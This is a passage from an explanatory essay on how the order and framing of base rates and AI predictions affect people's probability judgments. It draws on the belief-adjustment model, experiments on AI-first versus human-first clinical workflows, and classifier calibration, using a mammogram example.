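The cooperative principle might also be expected to make participants treat the base rate as relevant, since the experimenter chose to mention it. Schwarz and colleagues argue that people use other cues to decide whether the speaker cares about the base rate or the description, including which one changes from one judgment to the next. Kahneman and Tversky's participants judged five different people with the same base rate each time, which suggests that the task is about the differences between the people.

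A second experiment tested this with 48 American undergraduates, again using a base rate of 30% engineers. Students who judged only Jack put the chance that he was an engineer at 62% on average. Those who judged Dick first gave Jack 73%. Others judged Jack twice, first as a member of a group with 10% engineers and then of one with 30%, and gave 51% for the 30% group. So people used the base rate more when it was what varied, although they still gave it too little weight. Answering for the 10% group first may have anchored the last set of students low, so conversation may not explain the whole drop.

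A recruiter who asks an AI advisor about 30 applicants for one job will see 30 different descriptions and, if the advisor gives a base rate each time, the same number 30 times. If Schwarz and colleagues are right, the recruiter will come to treat the number as background, wherever it appears in the answer.

Readers will probably treat a chat assistant's answer much as they would treat a person's explanation, including by looking for meaning in the order. The assistant responds to the user's question in connected prose, with words like "but" and "however" that mark what matters. The students in the 1987 experiment discounted sentences from a computer, but nobody had chosen those sentences for the purpose, and the printout made this obvious by putting each one on its own line with an arbitrary number in front of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people discount whatever a computer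 produces. It also didn't involve anything like a chatbot, so the prediction about chat assistants is an inference.

If it is right, the conversational account does not always favour the last position. It favours whichever position readers believe is reserved for important things. In an argument or a story that may be the end, but news reports put the most important fact at the top, and many chat assistants open with their answer. A user who has learned to expect this may take the first sentence as the point and the rest as supporting detail. The same mechanism that produced recency in 1990 would then produce primacy. An advisor could also make the order matter less by stating the importance outright, for example by writing that the low base rate is the main reason she probably does not have cancer. (As Obrecht and Chesney found, though, a good explanation of why the base rate matters does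 not necessarily change people's estimates.)

Most of these experiments tested students. In *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019) retested seven well-known effects on random samples of American adults. Five of the effects involved mental shortcuts people use in judging others. Six of the seven appeared again, but they were notably smaller on average than in earlier studies of college students, and strongest among people who resembled those students. This average doesn't show the size of any single effect, but it is a reason to expect order to matter less for patients in general than for undergraduates.

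### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that predicts when the first item should count more and when the last one should. It doesn't depend on what readers believe about speakers. In the model, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it with each new item:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ is the belief before the new item, $S_k$ is the belief after it, and $s(x_k)$ is how strongly the item seems to support or oppose the claim. $R$ is the reference point against which the person judges the item. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, $R$ is 0 and $s(x_k)$ runs from −1 to +1. (In another version, for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, $R$ is the current belief.)

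The order effect comes from the weight $w_k$, which depends on the current belief:

- for evidence against the claim, $w_k = \alpha S_{k-1}$;
- for evidence in favour, $w_k = \beta(1 - S_{k-1})$.

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The weights make negative evidence lower a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raise a weak belief more than a strong one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, which applies the model to financial decisions.

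Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5, is fully sensitive to evidence (α = β = 1), and receives one item with a value of +0.5 and one with a value of −0.5. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the negative item comes first, it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the final belief is closer to the item that came last.

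A little algebra shows how large the gap is in general. If the positive item has strength $p$ and the negative item strength $n$, the two orders give final beliefs that differ by exactly

$$\alpha \beta \, p \, n$$

and the starting belief drops out. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap grows with the strength of the evidence on each side. It shrinks quickly if people are sluggish: halving both sensitivities cuts it to a quarter.

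Putting the mammogram into the model gives a striking result. Start at 0.5 and choose the strengths so that each fact on its own has the correct effect. The base rate then has a strength of −0.98, which takes the belief from 50% to 1%, and the positive result has a strength of +0.78, which takes it from 50% to 89%. With full sensitivity, the two orders give:

| Order | After the first fact | Final belief | Correct answer |
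|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, then positive result | 1% | 78% | 7.5% |
| Positive result, then base rate | 89% | 1.8% | 7.5% |

With the base rate first, the model's answer falls in the range that most of Eddy's physicians gave. This may be a coincidence, as the calculation assumes a perfectly sensitive reader and there are other explanations for the physicians' answers. With the base rate last, the model's answer of 1.8% is much closer to the true risk in percentage points, but it is less than a quarter of that risk. A woman who believed it might well decide to skip the follow-up. The model doesn't use Bayes' rule, so neither order makes it weigh both facts correctly.

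### When the model predicts primacy

All of this assumes the person updates after each item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call the step-by-step mode. In the end-of-sequence mode, the person gives one estimate after seeing everything. Hogarth and Einhorn propose that when the items are few and simple, the first one sets the starting point, and the person combines the rest into a single impression and adjusts once, usually by too little. The first item therefore has more influence than later ones (primacy), which is essentially Tetlock's argument. When the items are complex, people can't hold them all in mind, so they update as they go even when nobody asks them to. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items as the items accumulate, so the early ones dominate.

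| Conflicting evidence | Estimate after each item | One estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | recency | primacy |
| Short series, complex items | recency | recency |
| Long series | primacy | primacy |

The model predicts no order effect when all the items point the same way and people update after each one. That case is rarely of interest in base-rate problems, because neglecting the base rate matters most when it conflicts with the case details.

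The step-by-step predictions have held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the items conflicted, and stronger recency when they were further apart in subjective value, as the formula for the gap implies. The effect remained after training to help participants understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an early version of the model to auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in.

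Doctors also give more weight to information they read later. In an experiment published in 1998 by Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 315 family physicians judged a written case about a young woman with painful urination. Her history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results suggested otherwise. One group read the history and examination first, the other read the laboratory results first, and all the doctors estimated the probability of infection at each stage. Both groups started at about 67% after learning her main complaint. The doctors who read the laboratory results last finished at 51%, and those who read the history and examination last finished at 59%. A 1996 study by Chapman, Bergus and Elstein also found that later information counted more in clinical judgments.

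An eight-point difference is much smaller than the 76 points that the fully sensitive model gives for the mammogram, but these were doctors judging a familiar complaint, and the evidence on each side was weaker. The difference presumably led some of them to make different decisions about prescribing antibiotics. However, the experiment changed the order of the case details and left each doctor to supply the prior from experience. It therefore shows that expertise does not remove order effects, but not where a stated base rate should go.

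### A chat and a single written answer

The two modes suggest a difference between long chats with an AI advisor and single written answers from one, though this is an inference from the model, which Hogarth and Einhorn built for people weighing evidence on their own. A long chat resembles the step-by-step mode because the user reacts to each message before reading the next, while a single written answer resembles the end-of-sequence mode because she reads all of it before deciding what to think.

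Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) similarly infer, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, that repeated step-by-step interaction with AI may produce recency effects. Their experiment instead measured people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. The 240 participants moved those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If people under-adjust equally when judging the case itself, the gap between the two orders would be much smaller than in the calculation above, which assumes full sensitivity, and the starting point would matter more.

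In a chat, then, the model supports giving the base rate after the case details, where it usually comes anyway. But if she next mentions a lump, and then a pain in her shoulder, each new detail becomes the latest item and leaves the base rate further back. Repeating the 1% every time would be tedious and misleading, because she may apply it again to a probability that already includes it. The advisor could instead give an updated probability after each new detail, so that the latest thing she reads already takes the base rate into account.

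For a single written answer, the prediction depends on whether the reader finds the answer simple. Three sentences make a short series, but most people wouldn't find "8 times as common among women with breast cancer" simple. A nurse who reads such figures every week might take in the whole answer and then adjust from its first number, in which case the base rate should come first. A patient might revise her estimate after every sentence, in which case the base rate should come last. The advisor usually has no information about which kind of reader it has.

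Agranov and Reshidi's result for simultaneous information suggests a way to avoid choosing an order. Text can't present two facts at once, but one sentence can combine the base rate and the strength of the test, as in "of every 107 women who test positive at this screening, 8 have breast cancer." The reader then has no separate facts to put in order.

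## Does seeing the AI's conclusion first make people follow it?

The sentence "of every 107 women who test positive at this screening, 8 have breast cancer" is already a conclusion, the same 7.5% in another form. If the advisor opens with it, the woman may take it on trust. Researchers have studied the effect of showing an AI's conclusion first far more than where to put a base rate. They usually compare AI-first workflows with human-first ones, in which people judge before they see the AI's answer.

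People tend to agree with an AI more when they see its conclusion first, but the difference is often small. Some of what researchers call bias looks like reasonable trust.

### Anchoring, automation bias and good sense

Suppose the woman thinks she has an 80% chance of cancer, the AI gives 7.5%, and she settles on 10%. She may have sensibly taken the AI's advice because she has good reason to think it is more reliable than she is. She may have anchored on 7.5%, which can happen even with a meaningless number. (In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.) Or she may show automation bias, accepting the figure without checking the evidence because a computer produced it. Her final answer is 10% in every case,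 so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that automation bias can cause. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or adopt a wrong output without checking it. Anchoring can affect even someone who checks everything carefully, because it concerns how much weight they give the first item.

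In *Deciding fast and slow*, Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried to induce anchoring. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it was. Its accuracy on the test cases was about 66%, which the researchers lowered to 58% by reversing eight of its 36 predictions. Workers who had 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers who had 10. The researchers took this as a sign that people need time to adjust away from an anchor. In a second experiment, workers without the model did better than workers with it on the cases the model got wrong, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring reduces accuracy.

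Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that the workers were responding sensibly to false information. A short calculation supports this. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time without help, and that the worker and the model make their mistakes independently. If the model is 85% accurate, only the model is right in 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of cases, and only the worker is right in 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. When they disagree, the model is therefore right 34/43 = 79% of the time, so a worker who believed the researchers' 85% figure should usually have followed the model. With the model's true accuracy of 58%, the same calculation gives 48%, so the worker would have done about equally well by following the model or ignoring it.

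Collins also points out that the AI helped people on the cases it got right. The versions of the task that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks the usual problem is that people follow AI too little, and cites a 2024 review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Following a weak AI too often would also produce that pattern, so the review doesn't settle the matter. But Collins seems right on his main point, that showing wrong advice lowers accuracy is not enough to show a bias.

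A better test changes only when people see the AI's conclusion. Both groups end up with the same information, so by the argument from Bayes' rule their final answers should not differ. If they do, the order has affected them. But the experiment doesn't show which group made the mistake, because people can also anchor on their own first answers.

### Two measures of reliance

When people estimate a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

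$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. If the woman moves her estimate from 80% to 40% after the AI gives 7.5%, the weight is 40/72.5, or 0.55.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. The researchers call this moderate anchoring, but note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight, and that people typically give it only about 30%. By that standard, the experts gave the AI's estimate roughly the right weight.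 In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct assessment with the AI's wrong one. Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, since the same expert can judge the same image differently after two weeks.

For yes-or-no judgments, appropriate reliance takes two measures. Both use only cases in which the person's first judgment and the AI's advice disagree:

$$\text{mistakes corrected} = \frac{\text{wrong first judgments changed after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgments followed by right advice}}$$

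$$\text{right answers kept} = \frac{\text{right first judgments kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgments followed by wrong advice}}$$

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. It is therefore easy to raise either score while lowering the other.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten existing datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People corrected 34% of their mistakes after right advice and gave up 20% of their right answers after wrong advice, so they were fairly weak at telling the two apart. They were also reluctant to take advice of any kind, so the 80% of right answers they kept isn't strong evidence of good judgment.

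Neither measure works in an AI-first workflow, because the person doesn't record a judgment before seeing the AI's conclusion. Researchers have to compare groups instead, and look separately at the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

### Experiments that change the timing

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside each image, and eight committed to a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group.

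This gap understates the effect, because most findings were absent from most images and everyone agreed about those. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red flag appeared if the score was 60% or higher. A finding at 59% is hardly different from one at 60%, so a jump at that point suggests that people were responding to the flag. AI-first radiologists marked findings just below the cutoff as present 20% of the time, and findings just above it 48% of the time. In the human-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. That group rarely changed its diagnoses, so most of its smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the images.

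The extra agreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings with the clearest answers, when the AI was right, AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time and the human-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the human-first group 66%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone reached 94%. For findings that needed urgent care, the AI's flags influenced both groups almost equally, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those findings more carefully. With only 19 participants, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

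Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from written testimony with help from a supposed AI system. The researchers had invented the system so that they could control its errors. Its assessment fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the last. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. In the last case, 37% of the group that saw the assessment first judged correctly, against 66% of the group that judged first.

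This comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show that judging first protects people, because the second group had not yet seen the advice. Once that group saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the AI-first group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. At the step where they saw the AI's assessment, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three of those cases right.

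Few people fully accepted the wrong advice. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 participants agreed with it at the end of that step, while 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt, the only remaining option. They seem to have hedged when the AI contradicted the testimony. This counted as an error, but it is not an unreasonable response to a system that had agreed with the testimony twice before.

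The most recent medical trial is more favourable to showing the AI first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then submitted their answers to the AI and revised them. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its reasoning with the physician's. Two physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the results:

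| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two workflows could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, and this difference was statistically significant. (The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, as the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case twice.)

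In the review-summary experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterward. An exploratory analysis found that position changed the effect of the summaries but not of the reviews, a result that needs replication. People also sometimes misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved them more. The reverse happened in about 5%. Asking users whether an AI's opening line swayed them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

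These experiments suggest that order affects people's judgments when they can see an AI's conclusion, but they don't support a general rule that showing the conclusion first is worse. If the AI is more accurate than the person, as it was in the two medical experiments, being pulled toward its conclusion improves the person's judgments on average, though it makes them worse in cases the AI gets wrong.

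### When the advice is wrong

Wrong AI advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers gave 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half could see error-free suggestions, and half could see suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not vary when the physicians saw the advice, so it doesn't show whether a different order would help.

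Wrong advice that comes first can also change what evidence people collect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors could have discovered this, since they saw whether each patient recovered.

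The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so they overestimated the drug's effect in the "highly sensitive" group and were about right for the others. One explanation is that they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about 13 of the other 30, and so had almost nothing to compare the treated patients' recoveries with. If so, the label led the doctors to skip the comparison that would have shown that it was wrong. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing, and the doctors failed to notice.

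### Asking the user to commit first

The obvious remedy is to ask users for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Agudo and colleagues describe earlier support for this from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, although neither group avoided the error completely.

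The main drawback of having people judge first is that they then ignore good advice. The human-first radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 12% of findings, but they changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on about 90%, so by a rough calculation the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements (8% of all findings, compared with 4% for the radiologists). The standard of truth was the majority view of earlier radiologists, which is itself imperfect.

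This looks like anchoring on one's own judgment. The belief-adjustment model would predict something similar for a person who starts from the first simple item, whoever supplied it, and adjusts too little. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may also dislike reopening a finished decision. The human-first radiologists took no longer over each image, but they found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the AI-first group. If a hospital adopts the human-first workflow, its staff may stop consulting the AI.

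Another problem is that the user's first judgment can influence a chatbot. Everett and colleagues instructed theirs to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, then checked a sample of 58 cases. When the chatbot had received the physician's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time. When it had not received them, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

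A physician who sees an AI repeat her own diagnoses may take this as confirmation from a second source, when it is partly her own opinion. The same could happen to the woman with the mammogram if she types, "My mammogram was positive, so I probably have cancer, right?" A system can avoid this by reaching its conclusion before it receives the user's guess and showing that conclusion only after she has answered. The X-ray system worked this way, because its predictions came from the image alone. This is harder in an ordinary chat, where the guess often arrives in the same message as the facts.

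Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is still useful for measuring reliance or keeping a professional in practice, but there is only weak evidence that it makes the final answer more accurate. It reduced agreement with wrong advice in some experiments, but it also reduced agreement with right advice, and in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues it did not reliably protect the final decision.

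### Giving information without a recommendation

An AI could instead organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user, who would then have no AI conclusion to anchor on. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 doctors and other trauma-care providers. The providers watched 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each provider handled some cases without AI, some with an AI display that summarised the patient's information as it came in, and some with this kind of display plus a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

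The summary alone raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.26, which could be chance. The summary with a recommendation raised them by a factor of 1.80, a statistically significant improvement. The difference between the two displays was not significant, so these results don't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

The recommendations probably caused only part of the improvement. Many providers settled on an answer while the case was still unfolding, before any recommendation appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were correct with the display that would later show a recommendation and 55% with the one that would not, although both displays seem to have shown the same information up to that point. The recommendations did little harm. After they appeared, providers changed 15 answers from wrong to right when the recommendation was correct, and 2 to a wrong answer when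 it was incorrect.

A list of possibilities falls between raw information and a recommendation. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, gave 194 family physicians two written cases each. The physicians named a first diagnosis in each case, then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses in only one of them. They then read further findings that fitted more than one diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it, and the list did not significantly reduce their confidence. Three earlier studies by the same research group had found that such lists improved accuracy, so the lists may help in some way this experiment did not capture. But the researchers also suggest that physicians who find their own diagnosis on the list may become more confident in it.

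How much a user loses when the AI withholds its conclusion depends on whether she can reach it herself. A trauma surgeon often can, but the woman with the mammogram probably can't, and most participants in the cab experiments couldn't.

### Keeping the judgments independent

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues tested a version of this in which one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

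The researchers reanalyzed the ten datasets described above, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, and paired up people who had judged the same case without AI. In all ten datasets, pairing people was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged about 4.5.

The gain comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which on average were about 34 in every 100. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. The table shows how many of the 34 would end with the right answer under each of four ways of settling the disagreement.

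| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second, independent person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Advice helps, but people use too little of it. The second person does better because she has no earlier answer to defend. She sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. But people often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, and she overruled it in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the advised people had kept their right answers 80% of the time.

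Berger and colleagues don't report the last row, but it follows from their figures. On these averages, the tie-breaker does no better than accepting the AI's answer, though in some individual datasets people were more accurate than the AI. Where the AI is more accurate, the best argument for the tie-breaker may be that a human has approved every decision and can take responsibility for it. The arrangement needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

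Using a human tie-breaker also requires people who are reasonably good at the task. In Eddy's study of the mammogram problem, only about 5% of physicians gave the right answer. Suppose an AI always gives the right answer, and a second physician decides whenever the first disagrees with it. If the first physician is wrong, the second sides with the AI only 5% of the time, so the final answer is right in 5% + 95% × 5%, or about 10%, of cases. When most people make the same mistake, as they do with base rates, a human tie-breaker mostly repeats it.

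### Why this is only indirect evidence about base rates

These experiments all varied when people saw a conclusion, or something close to one such as a red flag or a summary, rather than when they saw a base rate. There are several reasons to expect people to respond differently to base rates.

Anchoring on a conclusion does no harm if the conclusion is right. A reader who starts from a base rate still has to adjust it for the details of the case, which she doesn't need to do if the advisor opens with a good conclusion.

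People may also follow an AI's conclusion because they assume the AI has already weighed the evidence about their case. They have no such reason to follow a base rate, which is a statistic about other people. Participants in the engineer-lawyer experiment ignored the base rate when they were given an uninformative description. A radiologist who sees the AI's red flag first and responds to it may be doing something quite different from a reader who is told "1% of the women screened."

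The experiments also don't show whether anyone used a base rate. None of them varied it and measured how people's answers changed, so nobody can calculate a prior weight from the results. Suppose the woman accepts the AI's 7.5%, and a friend from a group in which 10% of women have breast cancer then gets a positive result on the same test. If the woman tells her friend "7.5%" instead of 47%, she has followed the AI without learning that its answer depended on the base rate. The AI may also have used the wrong base rate, for instance because its training data contained too many cancers.

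The results are probably better evidence about the effect of the user's own first judgment. The woman with the mammogram has already made one when she opens the chat, so she is more like the radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They gave way to the AI in about one in 20 disagreements. She is less expert and may give way more easily. But if she is as reluctant to change her mind as they were, moving the base rate from the third sentence to the first will have little effect, and the advisor may need to address her guess by explaining why a positive result doesn't mean she probably has cancer.

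## Do people count the base rate twice, or not at all, when an AI gives a prediction?

An advisor has to say whether its number includes the base rate, because predictions with and without it look the same on a screen. The 7.5% in the mammogram example already includes the 1% base rate, so the woman should not adjust for it again. Some AI predictions leave the base rate out, and then someone has to account for it.

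### Two numbers for the same mammogram

Suppose a hospital reads mammograms with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier is 8 times as likely to mark an image as suspicious if the woman has cancer than if she doesn't. The probability of cancer it reports will depend on its training data, because a classifier learns how common a disease is in that data as well as what the disease looks like.

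If only 1% of the training images show cancer, a program can be right 99% of the time by calling every image healthy. Developers therefore often train on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained this way starts from even odds and reports 8:1 odds of cancer, or 89%. That would be correct if half the women at the screening had cancer. Since only 1% do, someone has to multiply the odds by 1:99, which gives 8:99, or 7.5%.

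Now suppose the developers calibrate a second classifier to the screening population, so that about 7.5% of the women for whom it reports 7.5% do have cancer. This number needs no correction. If the woman has read about base-rate neglect and applies the 1% again, she multiplies odds of 8:99 by 1:99 and gets 8:9,801, or about 0.08%. This mistake, called double counting, makes her answer about 90 times too low, and she may well skip the follow-up.

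The table shows where different users end up. The correct answer is always 7.5%.

| What the user does with the 1% | AI reports 89% (base rate left out) | AI reports 7.5% (base rate included) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 89% | 7.5% |
| Gives it half its proper weight | 45% | 0.8% |
| Applies it in full | 7.5% | 0.08% |

With the second classifier, ignoring the base rate does no harm, and users who have learned to take base rates seriously do worst. A course on base rates would help people use the first classifier but could hurt them with the second. Putting "1% of the women screened have breast cancer" at the top of the answer doesn't solve this, because the user still doesn't know whether to adjust the prediction for it.

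### A base rate from somewhere else

A prediction can also include a base rate that was right for the training data but is wrong for the user. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool built on data from a dengue outbreak, when dengue was more common than influenza or colds. After the outbreak, the tool may diagnose dengue too often.

The correction is to take the old base rate out and put the new one in:

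$$\text{correct odds} = \text{AI's odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the disease where people use the AI}}{\text{odds of the disease in the training data}}$$

Suppose 40% of feverish patients had dengue during the outbreak, 2% have it now, and the tool reports 80% for a patient. That is odds of 4:1. To replace the outbreak base rate with the current one, multiply those odds by (2/98)/(40/60), which gives a probability of about 11%.

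The error can also go the other way. If a hospital takes the calibrated mammogram classifier to a high-risk clinic where 10% of the women have cancer, its 7.5% prediction should become 47%. A user who multiplied the classifier's odds by the clinic's odds of 1:9 would get 0.9%, because the classifier's odds would still include the old base rate of 1%.

The correction assumes that the AI's probabilities were accurate for its training population and that the disease produces the same signs at the same rates in both places. The second assumption could easily fail for dengue, for example if worried people see a doctor earlier during an outbreak, while their symptoms are milder. The user also needs to know how common the disease was in the training data, which few users do. If the AI gives only a label, such as "dengue", the user has no odds to correct.

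### When the advice exaggerates a rare disease

Von Felten and colleagues tested what people do with labels like that. Their 46 UK participants first read how common three diseases are, in a text that described influenza as "common" and dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Participants then saw symptoms that did not clearly point to one disease and chose between common cold, influenza and dengue. After seeing an AI's diagnosis, they could change their answer. They judged 60 cases with advice from each of two models, without knowing how the models differed.

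The researchers had trained a balanced model on equal numbers of each disease and a skewed model on cases that were about 90% dengue. The skewed model was 95% accurate on its own training data, where always answering "dengue" would have scored about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of each disease, its accuracy fell to 73%, compared with 82% for the balanced model.

The two reliance measures moved in opposite directions:

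| | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected after right advice | 55% | 12% |
| Right answers kept after wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

People mostly resisted the skewed model, including when it was right, but its advice still influenced them. Compared with balanced advice, skewed advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold. Balanced advice lowered those odds by about a fifth, and skewed advice raised them by more than half. As people worked through the skewed model's cases, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before they saw the advice on each case. They seem to have absorbed some of the model's wrong base rate.

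The reliance scores are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the cases so that exactly half of each model's advice was wrong. This let them calculate both measures and kept the two models equally accurate, but it also gave participants good reason to be suspicious of the advice. The scores therefore don't show how people would treat a model that is right 82% of the time.

The mix of cases is a bigger problem. The balanced condition contained equal numbers of each disease, so about a third of the patients had dengue, which participants had just read was very rare. Anyone who believed this would almost never have answered "dengue", and would have been wrong about nearly all of those patients. They would also appear to rely too little on the AI, because rejecting its "dengue" diagnosis counted as a failure whenever the patient had dengue. The skewed condition had even more dengue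 cases, so part of the drop to 12% may reflect sensible use of the base rate.

Participants did not take the description very seriously, however. Before seeing balanced advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers see little neglect here, since dengue was the less common answer. For a disease with six local cases in Europe, 63 to 100 looks like a lot of neglect. Everyone had read about the frequencies before the first case, so a verbal base rate at the start was not enough to prevent it. (Nobody did the task without the descriptions, so the study can't show whether they helped a little.)

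Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, which worked better in their experiment. But a model trained on balanced data still has a base rate built in, and this one treated dengue and colds as equally common. That suited a test with equal numbers of each disease. In a European clinic, the model would diagnose dengue far too often.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's prediction can overlap with what its user already knows in other ways. If a doctor and an AI have looked at the same X-ray, the doctor counts it twice by treating the AI's opinion as independent. Economists call this correlation neglect.

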